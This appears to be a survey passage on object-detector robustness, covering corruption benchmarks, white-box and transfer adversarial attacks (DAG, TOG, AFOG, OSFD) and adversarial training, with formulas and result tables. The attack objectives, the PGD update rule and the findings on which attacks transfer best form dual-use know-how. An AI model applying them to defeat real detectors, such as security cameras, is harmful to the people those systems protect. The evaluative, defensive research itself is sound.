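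A higher clean score often goes with a higher corrupted score. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN stronger backbones, its clean score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. Improving the parts after the backbone helped less. Cascade R-CNN scored 4.1 points higher on clean images than the weakest Faster R-CNN, which has the same backbone, but only 1.9 points higher on corrupted ones.

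Newer detectors still perform much worse on corrupted images. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), YOLOv8s falls from 46.1 on COCO to 25.5 on the corrupted images. The paper's training method changes these scores to 45.0 and 27.0, again improving performance on corrupted images but reducing it on clean ones. *Differences in Detection* (2026) tested a detector with a backbone designed for robustness and found that it still performed much worse under moderate noise, although it detected some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones.

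Michaelis and colleagues also used real driving footage, because artificial fog isn't real fog. A detector trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain score is weak evidence that the detector can handle rain, because many of the "rainy" images only show wet roads. Darkness had a larger effect, lowering the score of a detector trained on daytime images from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images to the training set raised the scores for rain, snow and night, so the artificial corruptions seem to predict something about real conditions.

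### Sketches, tattoos and snow

Corruptions degrade a picture but leave its objects in place. In *COCO-O* (2023), Mao, Chen and colleagues collected new pictures that show COCO's 80 classes in unfamiliar forms. They searched the web for phrases such as "cartoon + dog + car" and labelled 26,624 objects in 6,782 images. The images fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. A standard Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO but averages 16.4 on COCO-O, with 25.1 for bad weather and 9.8 for sketches.

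A better detector would be expected to do better on both collections, so a higher COCO-O score alone doesn't show that it handles unfamiliar pictures unusually well. Mao and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the scores of eleven classic detectors. On this line, each extra point on COCO goes with 0.45 points on COCO-O. A detector's *effective robustness* is how far it lies above the line:

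$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{mAP on COCO-O} - 0.45 \times \text{mAP on COCO}.$$

For EVA, a large model from 2022, the line predicts $0.45 \times 64.2 = 28.9$ points on COCO-O. It scored 57.8, so its effective robustness is 28.9.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| YOLOR-D6 | 57.2 | 33.0 | +7.3 |
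| H-Deformable-DETR | 57.6 | 41.4 | +15.5 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| DINOv3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |

DETR beats Faster R-CNN by 4.6 points on COCO but by only 0.7 on COCO-O. YOLOR-D6 and H-Deformable-DETR score almost the same on COCO but differ by more than 8 points on COCO-O. Only H-Deformable-DETR had extra training data, which fits Mao and colleagues' view that much of the recent progress comes from more data.

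DINOv3's score does not drop at all on COCO-O, so it is no longer true that detectors in general fail on sketches and cartoons. The model may have learned what a dog looks like in any medium, or its training images may have included so many drawings that COCO-O is no longer unfamiliar. Mao and colleagues raised the second possibility for the large models of 2023. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to a user who wants to detect dogs in cartoons, but it does matter to anyone using the result to predict how the model will handle something truly new.

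### Why an attacker is a harder test

An attacker tailors changes in an image to a particular detector, so even a small change can reduce that detector's accuracy more than heavy fog, which isn't tailored to any detector.

To see why, suppose that a detector's confidence in a box changes by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$ when the $i$-th colour value in the image changes by $\delta_i$. Assume that the weights $w_i$ all have the same size $w$, but some are positive and some negative. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has $n = 921{,}600$ values. Random noise that moves each value up or down by $\epsilon$ mostly cancels itself out, and its typical total effect is

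$$\sqrt{n}\,w\epsilon = 960\,w\epsilon.$$

An attacker who knows the weights can move each value in the direction that lowers the confidence. The effects then add up to

$$n\,w\epsilon = 921{,}600\,w\epsilon,$$

which is 960 times as much, although no colour value has changed by more than before. Real detectors are not this simple, so the factor of 960 is only illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why a detector can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

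Michaelis and colleagues found that, even without an attacker, the size of a change to an image poorly predicts how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness changes alter pixel values across the whole image but leave local structure intact, and detectors still perform fairly well. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels but severely degrades detection.

The corrupted score is also an average over 75 conditions, and an attacker needs only one that works. That condition can be a natural one. For example, a burglar who knows that a camera's detector is weak at night can come at night. A bad result under common corruptions is therefore a warning about security, but a good one doesn't show how the detector would respond to changes chosen to defeat it.

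Training a detector to resist attacks doesn't necessarily help with natural changes either. Mao and colleagues tested RobustDet, a version of the SSD detector trained on both clean and attacked images. It scored 31.0 on COCO and 13.7 on COCO-O, while ordinary SSD scored 42.0 and 18.7. Its effective robustness was −0.28, slightly worse than ordinary SSD's −0.18.

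## How are attacks on detectors tested on these benchmarks, and what do they do to the scores?

To test an attack, researchers first score a trained detector on a benchmark's test photographs, which gives the clean score. They then alter every photograph within some limit, run the detector again, and score the new boxes against the same human labels, which gives the robust score. White-box attacks often lower a detector's mAP from 50 or more to below 10 with changes that people can hardly see.

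The limit keeps the labels valid. If an attacker could repaint the photograph of the woman and her dogs, people might not see the dogs either, and a detector that missed them would be correct.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

Developers train a detector by lowering its *loss*, a number that measures how far its output is from the labels. They keep the photographs fixed and adjust the detector's weights $\theta$. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph. For an image $x$ with true boxes and classes $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

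$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

An attacker who wants a particular wrong output $y^*$ instead makes that output look right to the detector:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x + \delta,\, y^*;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

To make the detector miss every object, for example, the attacker sets $y^*$ to an empty list. The attacker doesn't need the human labels, because the detector's own output on the clean photograph is usually close enough to them.

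A detector's loss usually combines errors about whether an object is present, where it is and what it is. A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a recognition model, which can only get the class wrong.

| Outcome | Example from the dog-walking photograph | Effect on AP |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | no box around the woman | recall falls |
| Fabrication | "person" boxes on empty pavement | falls if the false boxes rank above hits |
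| Mislabelling | a well-placed box on a dog, labelled "cat" | one missed dog and one false cat |
| Shifting | a "dog" box too far to one side | one missed dog and one false dog |
| Slowdown | so many boxes that processing takes longer | none from the delay itself |

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses *mislabelling* only for cases where the classes change but the set of correct boxes stays the same. Many attacks instead produce a mixture of missing, false and mislabelled boxes.

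An attacker can slow a detector by making it propose more boxes, which creates more work for non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes. This delay matters for live video. mAP doesn't measure speed, so a test has to time the detector separately.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first large tests of attacks on detectors in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They attacked Faster R-CNN, which picks out regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns a wrong class to each region that contains an object and alters the image until the detector scores the wrong classes above the correct ones.

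On the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007, DAG reduced the mAP of four versions of Faster R-CNN to between 2.0 and 5.9:

| Backbone | Training images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.7 | 3.6 |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.1 | 2.0 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.1 | 5.9 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.1 | 3.4 |

With either backbone, the version trained on more photographs had the higher clean score and the lower attacked score.

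Xie and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the photograph. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the changes but destroys their pattern. The VGG-16 detector trained on VOC 2007 scored 68.7 on these images, almost the same as its clean score of 69.1, so the damage done by the unshuffled perturbations came from their pattern.

Each step of DAG could alter a colour value by at most 0.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, and the attack stopped when it had succeeded on every region or after 150 steps. It had no separate limit on the total change, which could in principle reach 75 but stayed below 10 in the example that Xie and colleagues show.

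### TOG and the choice of outcome

In *TOG* (short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient"), Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) let the attacker choose the outcome. The family includes separate attacks that make objects vanish, fabricate them or mislabel them. The researchers capped the perturbation at 0.031, or about 8/255, and tested two versions each of YOLOv3 and SSD, which were popular for live video.

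| Detector and test set | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 12.7 |

The mislabelling column is for attacks that pushed each object towards the class the detector ranked least likely. The last column is for a *universal* perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. It does less damage because it isn't fitted to each image, but it is fast to use. For one detector, the pattern took eight hours to compute in advance and then about a thousandth of a second to apply, compared with 0.37 seconds for a vanishing attack fitted to a single image.

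Chow and colleagues don't state their IoU threshold. They probably used mAP at IoU 0.5 for both datasets, because YOLOv3 scores much lower than 54.9 under COCO's ten-threshold rule.

The three outcomes would look very different to a guard. In a test photograph of a person riding a bicycle, the vanishing attack removed both boxes, while the fabrication attack covered the picture in false boxes with high confidence. One mislabelling attack turned the person and bicycle into a dog on a horse, and another turned both into buses. Yet mAP was close to zero for all of these attacks, so the guard couldn't tell from the score which kind of failure to expect.

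### AFOG and twelve transformers

Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and SSD are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer detectors use *transformers*, which combine information from distant parts of the image through a mechanism called attention. Attacks computed on convolutional detectors often had little effect on transformer-based ones, so it was unclear whether transformers were hard to attack or needed a different attack.

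Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve of these detectors directly in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (ICCV 2025). All twelve are transformer detectors in the paper's terms, though most have convolutional backbones, such as ResNet-50. The attack, AFOG, learns which areas of each photograph are most vulnerable and concentrates the changes there. This made it about 15% more effective on average than the same attack without the learned map. The budget was again 0.031. AFOG has a general version and two special ones, for vanishing and fabrication.

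| Detector | Clean | General | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
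| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

DINO here is a detector design that works with many backbones and is unrelated to the DINOv3 backbone. The clean scores match COCO mAP. Yahn and colleagues say they used COCO's test-dev images, but they probably used the validation set, because they report 5,000 images, which is the size of that set.

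When each detector faces the most damaging of the three versions, none keeps more than 5.1 points. DETA keeps 25.6 points under the general version but only 3.7 under the vanishing version, so testing only the general version would make it seem much more resistant to attack than the other detectors.

This is a general problem with robust scores. Let $S(\delta)$ be a detector's score after an attacker adds the changes $\delta$ to the test images, and let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes within the budget. For any attack that stays within the budget,

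$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} S(\delta) \;\le\; S(\delta_{\text{attack}}).$$

The left side is the detector's score against the best possible attacker. Nobody knows how to compute it exactly for a large detector, so researchers report the right side, which is always equal or higher. A low robust score therefore proves that the detector is vulnerable, but a high one may only mean that the attack was poor.

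A detector can score very low and still find some objects. When the AFOG attack failed on a photograph, the most common reason was that the detector still found the main subject, such as a person, and that could be the only detection that matters for an alarm.

Yahn and colleagues also claim a large improvement over earlier attacks. AFOG left a Swin transformer with 7.3 points, while the next strongest attack in their comparison left it with 42.3. That second attack was a transfer attack, though with twice the budget, so the gap mostly shows how much an attacker gains from access to the target. On the older YOLOv3, TOG was slightly stronger than AFOG, leaving 0.6 points rather than 2 to 3.

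### Why published attacks are hard to compare

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, surveyed several dozen attacks and concluded that their published results are almost impossible to compare because nearly every part of the test differed.

Many papers write an attack's budget as $\epsilon$, but the symbol has different meanings. In EBAD, a mislabelling attack, $\epsilon$ is a hard limit on the change to the final image. In CAA, another mislabelling attack, it limits only each step, and the steps can add up. Winter and colleagues ran both with $\epsilon = 10$ and measured the largest change to any colour value, which was exactly 10 for EBAD and 43.5 on average for CAA. A third attack, OSFD, produced a maximum change of 7 when its $\epsilon$ was 5.

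The test images differ too. OSFD used 2,000 images from VOC 2012, while other papers used the whole VOC 2007 test set, COCO, or specialist collections such as aerial photographs. Some attacks work only on certain detector designs. For example, PhantomSponges, which makes a detector report objects that aren't there and slows it down, can only be computed on a YOLO detector.

Papers that report an attack success rate don't agree on what success is:

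- For EBAD, the detector must give the chosen object the attacker's target class, in a box with an IoU above 0.3.
- For ASC, a vanishing attack, a detection survives if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that depends on the detector.
- For ShiftAttack, the object must have no correct box but must still have a misplaced box with the right class.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to call a dog a cat, and the detector draws a "cat" box on it with an IoU of 0.4. This is a success under EBAD's rule but not under ShiftAttack's, which requires the class to stay the same. Two attacks with an 80% success rate may therefore have changed the detector's output in quite different ways.

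Even a consistently defined budget may not measure how noticeable a change is to people. Winter and colleagues compared the maximum change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images are and tends to agree with human judgements. OSFD had the smallest maximum change, 7, but an LPIPS of about 0.2. EBAD had a maximum change of 10 but an LPIPS of 0.11, so it was probably harder to see. After looking at examples, they judged that changes were hardly visible below an LPIPS of 0.2 and visible above 0.3. They did not test these cut-offs on a panel of viewers, so they are a rough guide.

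Image size can affect the score more than any of this. Detectors usually resize a photograph before processing it, and AFOG computes its changes on the resized version. When Winter and colleagues ran AFOG against DETR on VOC 2007, the detector scored 13.2 on the resized attacked images and 66.6 after they returned the same images to their original size. Most of the attack's effect disappeared, even though they allowed a maximum change of 30, almost four times the limit in the original paper.

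So the robust score also depends on where the attacker can intervene. Someone who can change the pixel values just before they enter the detector can lower the score more than someone who can only supply a photograph. An attacker who planned for the resizing might still push the score below 66.6, so this figure doesn't show that resizing is a good defence.

### Separating where from what

Winter and colleagues ran their own comparison, using the same test images and metrics for every attack. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC 2007 test set, whose classes COCO also covers, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. They chose attacks that change the whole image and have public code. No vanishing attack met these criteria, and they excluded patches because a patch is meant to be visible and needs a different kind of budget.

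They reported two new metrics alongside mAP. The first, $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, is average precision with all classes merged into one, "object". A box on a dog counts as a hit if it is well placed, whatever its label. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR). For each true object, the scoring code takes the most confident box that overlaps it enough and checks whether the label is right:

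$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{objects found and correctly labelled}}{\text{all true objects}}.$$

If an attack on a perfect detector keeps every box but changes every label, for example from "dog" to "cat", mAP and CSR both fall from 100 to 0, while $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ stays at 100. If the attack removes every box instead, all three metrics fall to 0. A high $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ with a low CSR therefore indicates mislabelling.

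A low CSR doesn't by itself show that an attack caused mislabelling. The denominator includes objects the detector missed, so a vanishing attack also lowers CSR, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localization failures. Dividing by only the objects the detector found would have avoided this problem.

Here are their results for YOLOv3, with attacks computed using that detector:

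| Attack | Intended outcome | mAP | AP-loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD, $\epsilon = 30$ | mislabelling | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| CAA, $\epsilon = 10$ | mislabelling | 12.3 | 41.6 | 37.6 |
| OSFD | any error | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| PhantomSponges | fabrication | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

EBAD comes closest to the imaginary attack that changes only labels, because the detector still finds most objects but often mislabels them. CAA also worsens localization. Winter and colleagues attribute this to false objects that appear when the attack alters the context of a scene.

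Under OSFD, more than a quarter of the objects still have a well-placed, correctly labelled box, yet $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ is only 5.2. This is probably because false boxes with higher confidence rank above the correct ones. A user would have to look through many false boxes to find the correct ones.

Both new metrics also count every object equally, instead of weighting classes equally as mAP does, so people affect them much more than dining tables do. That may suit a security camera, but it means a drop in $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ isn't directly comparable with a drop in mAP.

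### Attacks computed on another detector

In 2017, Xie and colleagues also tested transfer attacks on the same VOC images. Each row below shows the detectors' mAP after an attack computed on the detector named at the left. The first two detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN. R-FCN has a different design, and the attacker never uses it to compute an attack.

| Attack computed on | ZFNet | VGG-16 | R-FCN |
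|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 69.1 | 78.1 |
| ZFNet | 3.6 | 66.0 | 75.9 |
| VGG-16 | 56.4 | 5.9 | 74.8 |
| Both, added together | 4.0 | 7.0 | 71.6 |

The attack computed on ZFNet lowers the VGG-16 detector's score by only 3 points, but a direct attack lowers it to 5.9. Someone who saw only the first result might think the detector resists attack.

Attacks transferred better between detectors with the same backbone. The attack on one ZFNet detector lowered the score of another, trained on more photographs, from 61.1 to 22.2. In a separate test on 687 images, the backbone mattered more than the task. An attack on a VGG segmentation model, which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, lowered the VGG-16 detector's score from 68.9 to 56.3, while an attack on the ZFNet detector lowered the VGG-16 detector's score only to 66.6.

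But an attack doesn't always transfer well between detectors that share a design. Winter and colleagues computed TOG's vanishing attack on the TOG developers' copy of YOLOv3, then tried it on another implementation of YOLOv3. The first copy's score fell from 78.7 to 17.2, while the second's fell only from 75.8 to 66.9. It is unclear why the first copy still scored 17.2 when Chow and colleagues had reported less than 1 for the same attack.

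An attacker who wants a particular failure may also get a different one on a detector they haven't tested. In an example from Chow and colleagues, image changes designed to make SSD300 mislabel objects made SSD512 detect objects that weren't there.

Winter and colleagues measured transfer for their newer attacks. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost, so a fall from 80 to 20 is a 75% loss. A dagger marks detectors that the attacker used to compute the attack.

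| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA, $\epsilon = 30$ | EBAD, $\epsilon = 30$ | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 67.3 | 16.0† |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4† | 10.9 |
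| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD is by far the strongest attack here. An attacker with access only to YOLOv3 can use it to cut the mAP of every other detector except DINO by more than 84%. Its changes are also less visible as measured by LPIPS, at about 0.2 compared with 0.31 for CAA and 0.40 for EBAD at these settings, so its advantage doesn't come simply from changing images more visibly. OSFD is slow, averaging 44 seconds per image, though CAA took 84.

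PhantomSponges lowers mAP the least, but it uses the same pattern on every image and is designed to add false objects while keeping the real detections. mAP is a poor measure of that goal, and it does not measure how much the attack slows the detector down, which is its other goal.

In tests by Winter and colleagues, only DINO with Swin-L held up well, so the results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors. OSFD reduced the mAP of DETR, a transformer detector, by about 90%. An attack computed on a convolutional network reduced the mAP of Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T transformer backbone by 85.5%.

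DINO differs from the others in more than its use of transformers. It has the highest clean score and a large backbone. The version that Yahn and colleagues tested has more than 200 million parameters, compared with 40 million for the smaller DETR. Winter and colleagues also acknowledge that the attackers never used DINO to compute their changes. When they computed OSFD on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller Swin transformer, DINO's loss rose from 27.3% to 40.2%. This fits the pattern from 2017, when attacks transferred better between similar backbones. An attack computed on a detector more similar to DINO might do even more damage.

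A direct attack lowers scores far more than a transfer attack. Yahn and colleagues reduced the COCO score of DINO with Swin-L from 56.8 to 7.3, and to 2.4 with the vanishing version of the attack. The two papers used different test images and mAP rules, so their figures can't be subtracted from each other, but those differences don't explain such a large contrast. A transfer attack tries one set of changes chosen for another model. If those changes do little harm, many others within the same budget may still work, and a white-box attacker can search for them.

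The weak transfer result is still useful to a defender who can keep the detector's weights secret, but much less so to one who installs a detector from a public collection, because an attacker can download the same weights and attack them directly.

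## Does a detector with a higher clean score withstand attack better?

A detector with a higher clean score does not reliably withstand attack better. A white-box attacker can reduce almost any ordinary detector's score to near zero, whether its clean score is 40 or 60. Training a detector on attacked images makes it much harder to defeat but usually lowers its clean score, so a buyer who compares only clean scores will tend to reject the detectors that resist attack best.

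### Sixty-one detectors under the same attacks

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (May 2025) introduced DetecBench, a tool that attacks or corrupts test images in the same way for many detectors. Its developers ran 4,087 evaluations on 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to recent transformers. Nearly all the detectors were trained on COCO, because the developers found only two public ones trained on VOC.

The attacks use the detector's gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The simplest attack, FGSM, takes a single step in that direction. BIM takes many smaller steps, and after each one it cuts back any change that exceeds the budget:

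$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(x + \delta_t,\, y;\, \theta))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. PGD is the same attack from a random starting point. DetecBench's reliability measure (ReM) is a detector's lowest mAP under BIM and PGD, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

The tool also has 25 corruptions. Fifteen are the common corruptions, and the other ten take account of depth or video, such as fog that thickens with distance. The generalization ability measure (GAM) is the lowest mAP under any one corruption at the middle severity, whereas the 2019 corruption benchmark uses an average. GAM leaves out two kinds of video compression that took too much computation to run on every detector.

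Higher clean scores correlated strongly with higher GAM scores. But every GAM score was very low, because depth-aware fog and two kinds of motion blur defeated nearly all the detectors.

The results for attacks are less clear. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes a "weak positive correlation" between clean score and ReM, but later concludes that there is none, and its summary table agrees. The appendix, however, reports a high positive correlation for most detectors under FGSM, the one-step attack. The paper found no visible correlation between ReM and GAM, so a detector that performs well in fog isn't necessarily hard to attack.

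The backbone seems to matter more than the clean score. The detector TOOD had a fairly high ReM with a Swin transformer backbone but one of the lowest with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Across all detectors, transformer backbones had only a slight advantage under attack, and the number of parameters had a moderate effect.

It is also unclear how the strongest detectors performed under attack. The paper lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors with good reliability under attack, but later says the team lacked the computing power to attack it or Co-DETR. These two had the best combination of clean and corrupted scores, so leaving them out could have hidden a correlation or made a weak one look stronger.

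### How the attack changes the answer

Clean and robust scores can correlate only if the attack leaves the detectors with different scores. DetecBench's developers found that attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced almost all segmentation models' scores to near zero, which made correlations meaningless. They don't say this about detectors, but it probably applies to many of them too. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) reports that three ordinary detectors with clean COCO scores of 40.5 to 41.9 all fell to 0.5 or less at half that budget.

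A weak attack can produce a high correlation between clean and attacked scores even if no detector resists the attack better than the others. For example, the correlation would be perfect if every detector kept exactly 40% of its clean score. This may partly explain the high correlation under FGSM.

Among the twelve transformer detectors that Yahn and colleagues attacked, those with higher clean scores tended to score higher under the general version of the attack. This apparent advantage disappeared when each detector faced the most damaging of the three versions. The paper doesn't report correlations, but its scores are enough to calculate them. The correlation between clean score and score under attack is 0.52 for the general version and −0.06 for the most damaging one, where 1 is a perfect positive relation and 0 is none. Twelve detectors are too few for a precise estimate.

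DetecBench used only generic attacks, which raise the detector's overall loss, and none meant to make objects vanish. Its developers chose generic attacks so that the same attack would work on every detector design, and they acknowledge that attacks made for detectors might reveal other weaknesses.

The strongest evidence for relying on the clean score comes from transfer attacks. When Winter and colleagues computed the OSFD attack on YOLOv3, detectors with higher clean scores mostly lost a smaller share of their mAP. But DINO accounts for most of this trend, and it may have lost little because it differs so much from YOLOv3, not because it is more accurate.

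### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a detector resist attack. During training, the developer attacks each photograph and teaches the detector to give the right boxes and classes anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\max_i|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The developer has to recompute the attack as the weights change, because perturbations that fooled an earlier version of the detector may not fool the current one. This makes training slow. An attack that takes 20 steps, for example, adds 20 gradient calculations to every weight update.

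Li and colleagues tested several kinds of adversarial training on VOC 2007, with a budget of 8/255. They attacked each finished detector directly with 20-step PGD, once to raise its classification loss and once to raise its box loss. These are the scores for mAP at IoU 0.5:

| Detector and training | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
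| SSD, adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| SSD, adversarial with robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial with robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Plain adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 21.9 points on clean images and raised it by 18.9 points, to 19.0, under the attack on classes. Two more elaborate methods did about as well under that attack. Faster R-CNN scored 18.2 with MTD, which chooses between the classification and box losses when it computes the training attacks, and 19.1 with CWAT, which gives more weight to rare classes.

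### Starting from a robust backbone

The rows with a robust backbone have higher scores on both clean and attacked images. Developers usually train a backbone to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection with one label per image, before they add the rest of the detector. Earlier work used an ordinary backbone and started adversarial training only at the detection stage. Li and colleagues started with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, because they reasoned that adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are usually small.

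The detector can lose this head start if its backbone changes too quickly in the second stage. Li and colleagues got the best results by training the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. At the full rate, the clean score fell from 69.7 to 54.2 and the score under attack from 32.2 to 21.2 with the same optimizer. Freezing the backbone gave a clean score of 64.5 and a score under attack of 30.0.

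The method also takes fairly little compute. Several robust backbones are free to download, and a faster training procedure called FreeAT uses each gradient to update both the weights and the attack. The resulting detectors did about as well as ones trained with full 20-step attacks, which took 20 times as long to train.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with a budget of 4/255. Each cell in this table gives the clean COCO mAP, then the score under the attack on classes.

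| Training and backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 40.5 / 0.0 | 41.9 / 0.5 | 41.4 / 0.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 24.4 / 10.6 | 22.6 / 10.7 | 28.4 / 11.0 |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 29.9 / 14.8 | 30.5 / 15.5 | 31.8 / 16.8 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 34.3 / 19.0 | 35.6 / 19.8 | 34.2 / 19.9 |

The clean score drops from the first row to the second, while the robust score rises. After that, both rise. A higher clean score therefore suggests better robustness if all the detectors had adversarial training, but it is misleading if some had only ordinary training. Someone choosing from the whole table by clean score would pick FCOS with ordinary training, which is almost useless under attack.

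The three designs work differently, but with the same robust backbone they score within 2 points of one another under attack. Li and colleagues therefore made the ConvNeXt-T backbone deeper and the rest of each detector smaller. For FCOS, this raised the clean score from 35.6 to 36.6 and the robust score from 19.8 to 21.0, and made the detector slightly faster.

Small objects remain a weak point. For Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50, the score under attack fell from 40.7 to 22.2 on large objects and from 15.0 to 5.6 on small ones.

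### Which attacks to train on

To find out which attacks make the best training material, Winter and colleagues trained two of their detectors further on attacked VOC 2007 images and repeated their earlier tests. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP. CAA and EBAD are mislabelling attacks, OSFD causes any kind of error, and PhantomSponges adds false objects.

| Further training on | Clean | CAA, $\epsilon = 30$ | EBAD, $\epsilon = 50$ | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
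|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, $\epsilon = 30$ | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, $\epsilon = 50$ | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

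Training on one attack gave uneven protection against the others. The model trained on OSFD was weak against strong EBAD, and the one trained on EBAD was weak against OSFD. The model trained on a mixture of the two did well against both, and its clean score was only 2.8 points below the original model's. Winter and colleagues conclude that it is best to combine strong attacks with different aims. Their results for Faster R-CNN support this. Under OSFD, it scored 38.0 after training on CAA alone and 65.8 after training on the same mixture. Its clean score fell from 79.3 to 74.3.

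They also tried mixing clean images into the training set, but advise against it because the clean score recovered little and the robust scores dropped a lot. When only 25% of the training images were attacked with CAA, YOLOv3 scored 2.0 points higher on clean images than with full CAA training, but 30.0 points lower under OSFD. The choice is less obvious for Faster R-CNN trained on OSFD, which gained 3.3 points on clean images and lost 9.4 under OSFD with the same change.

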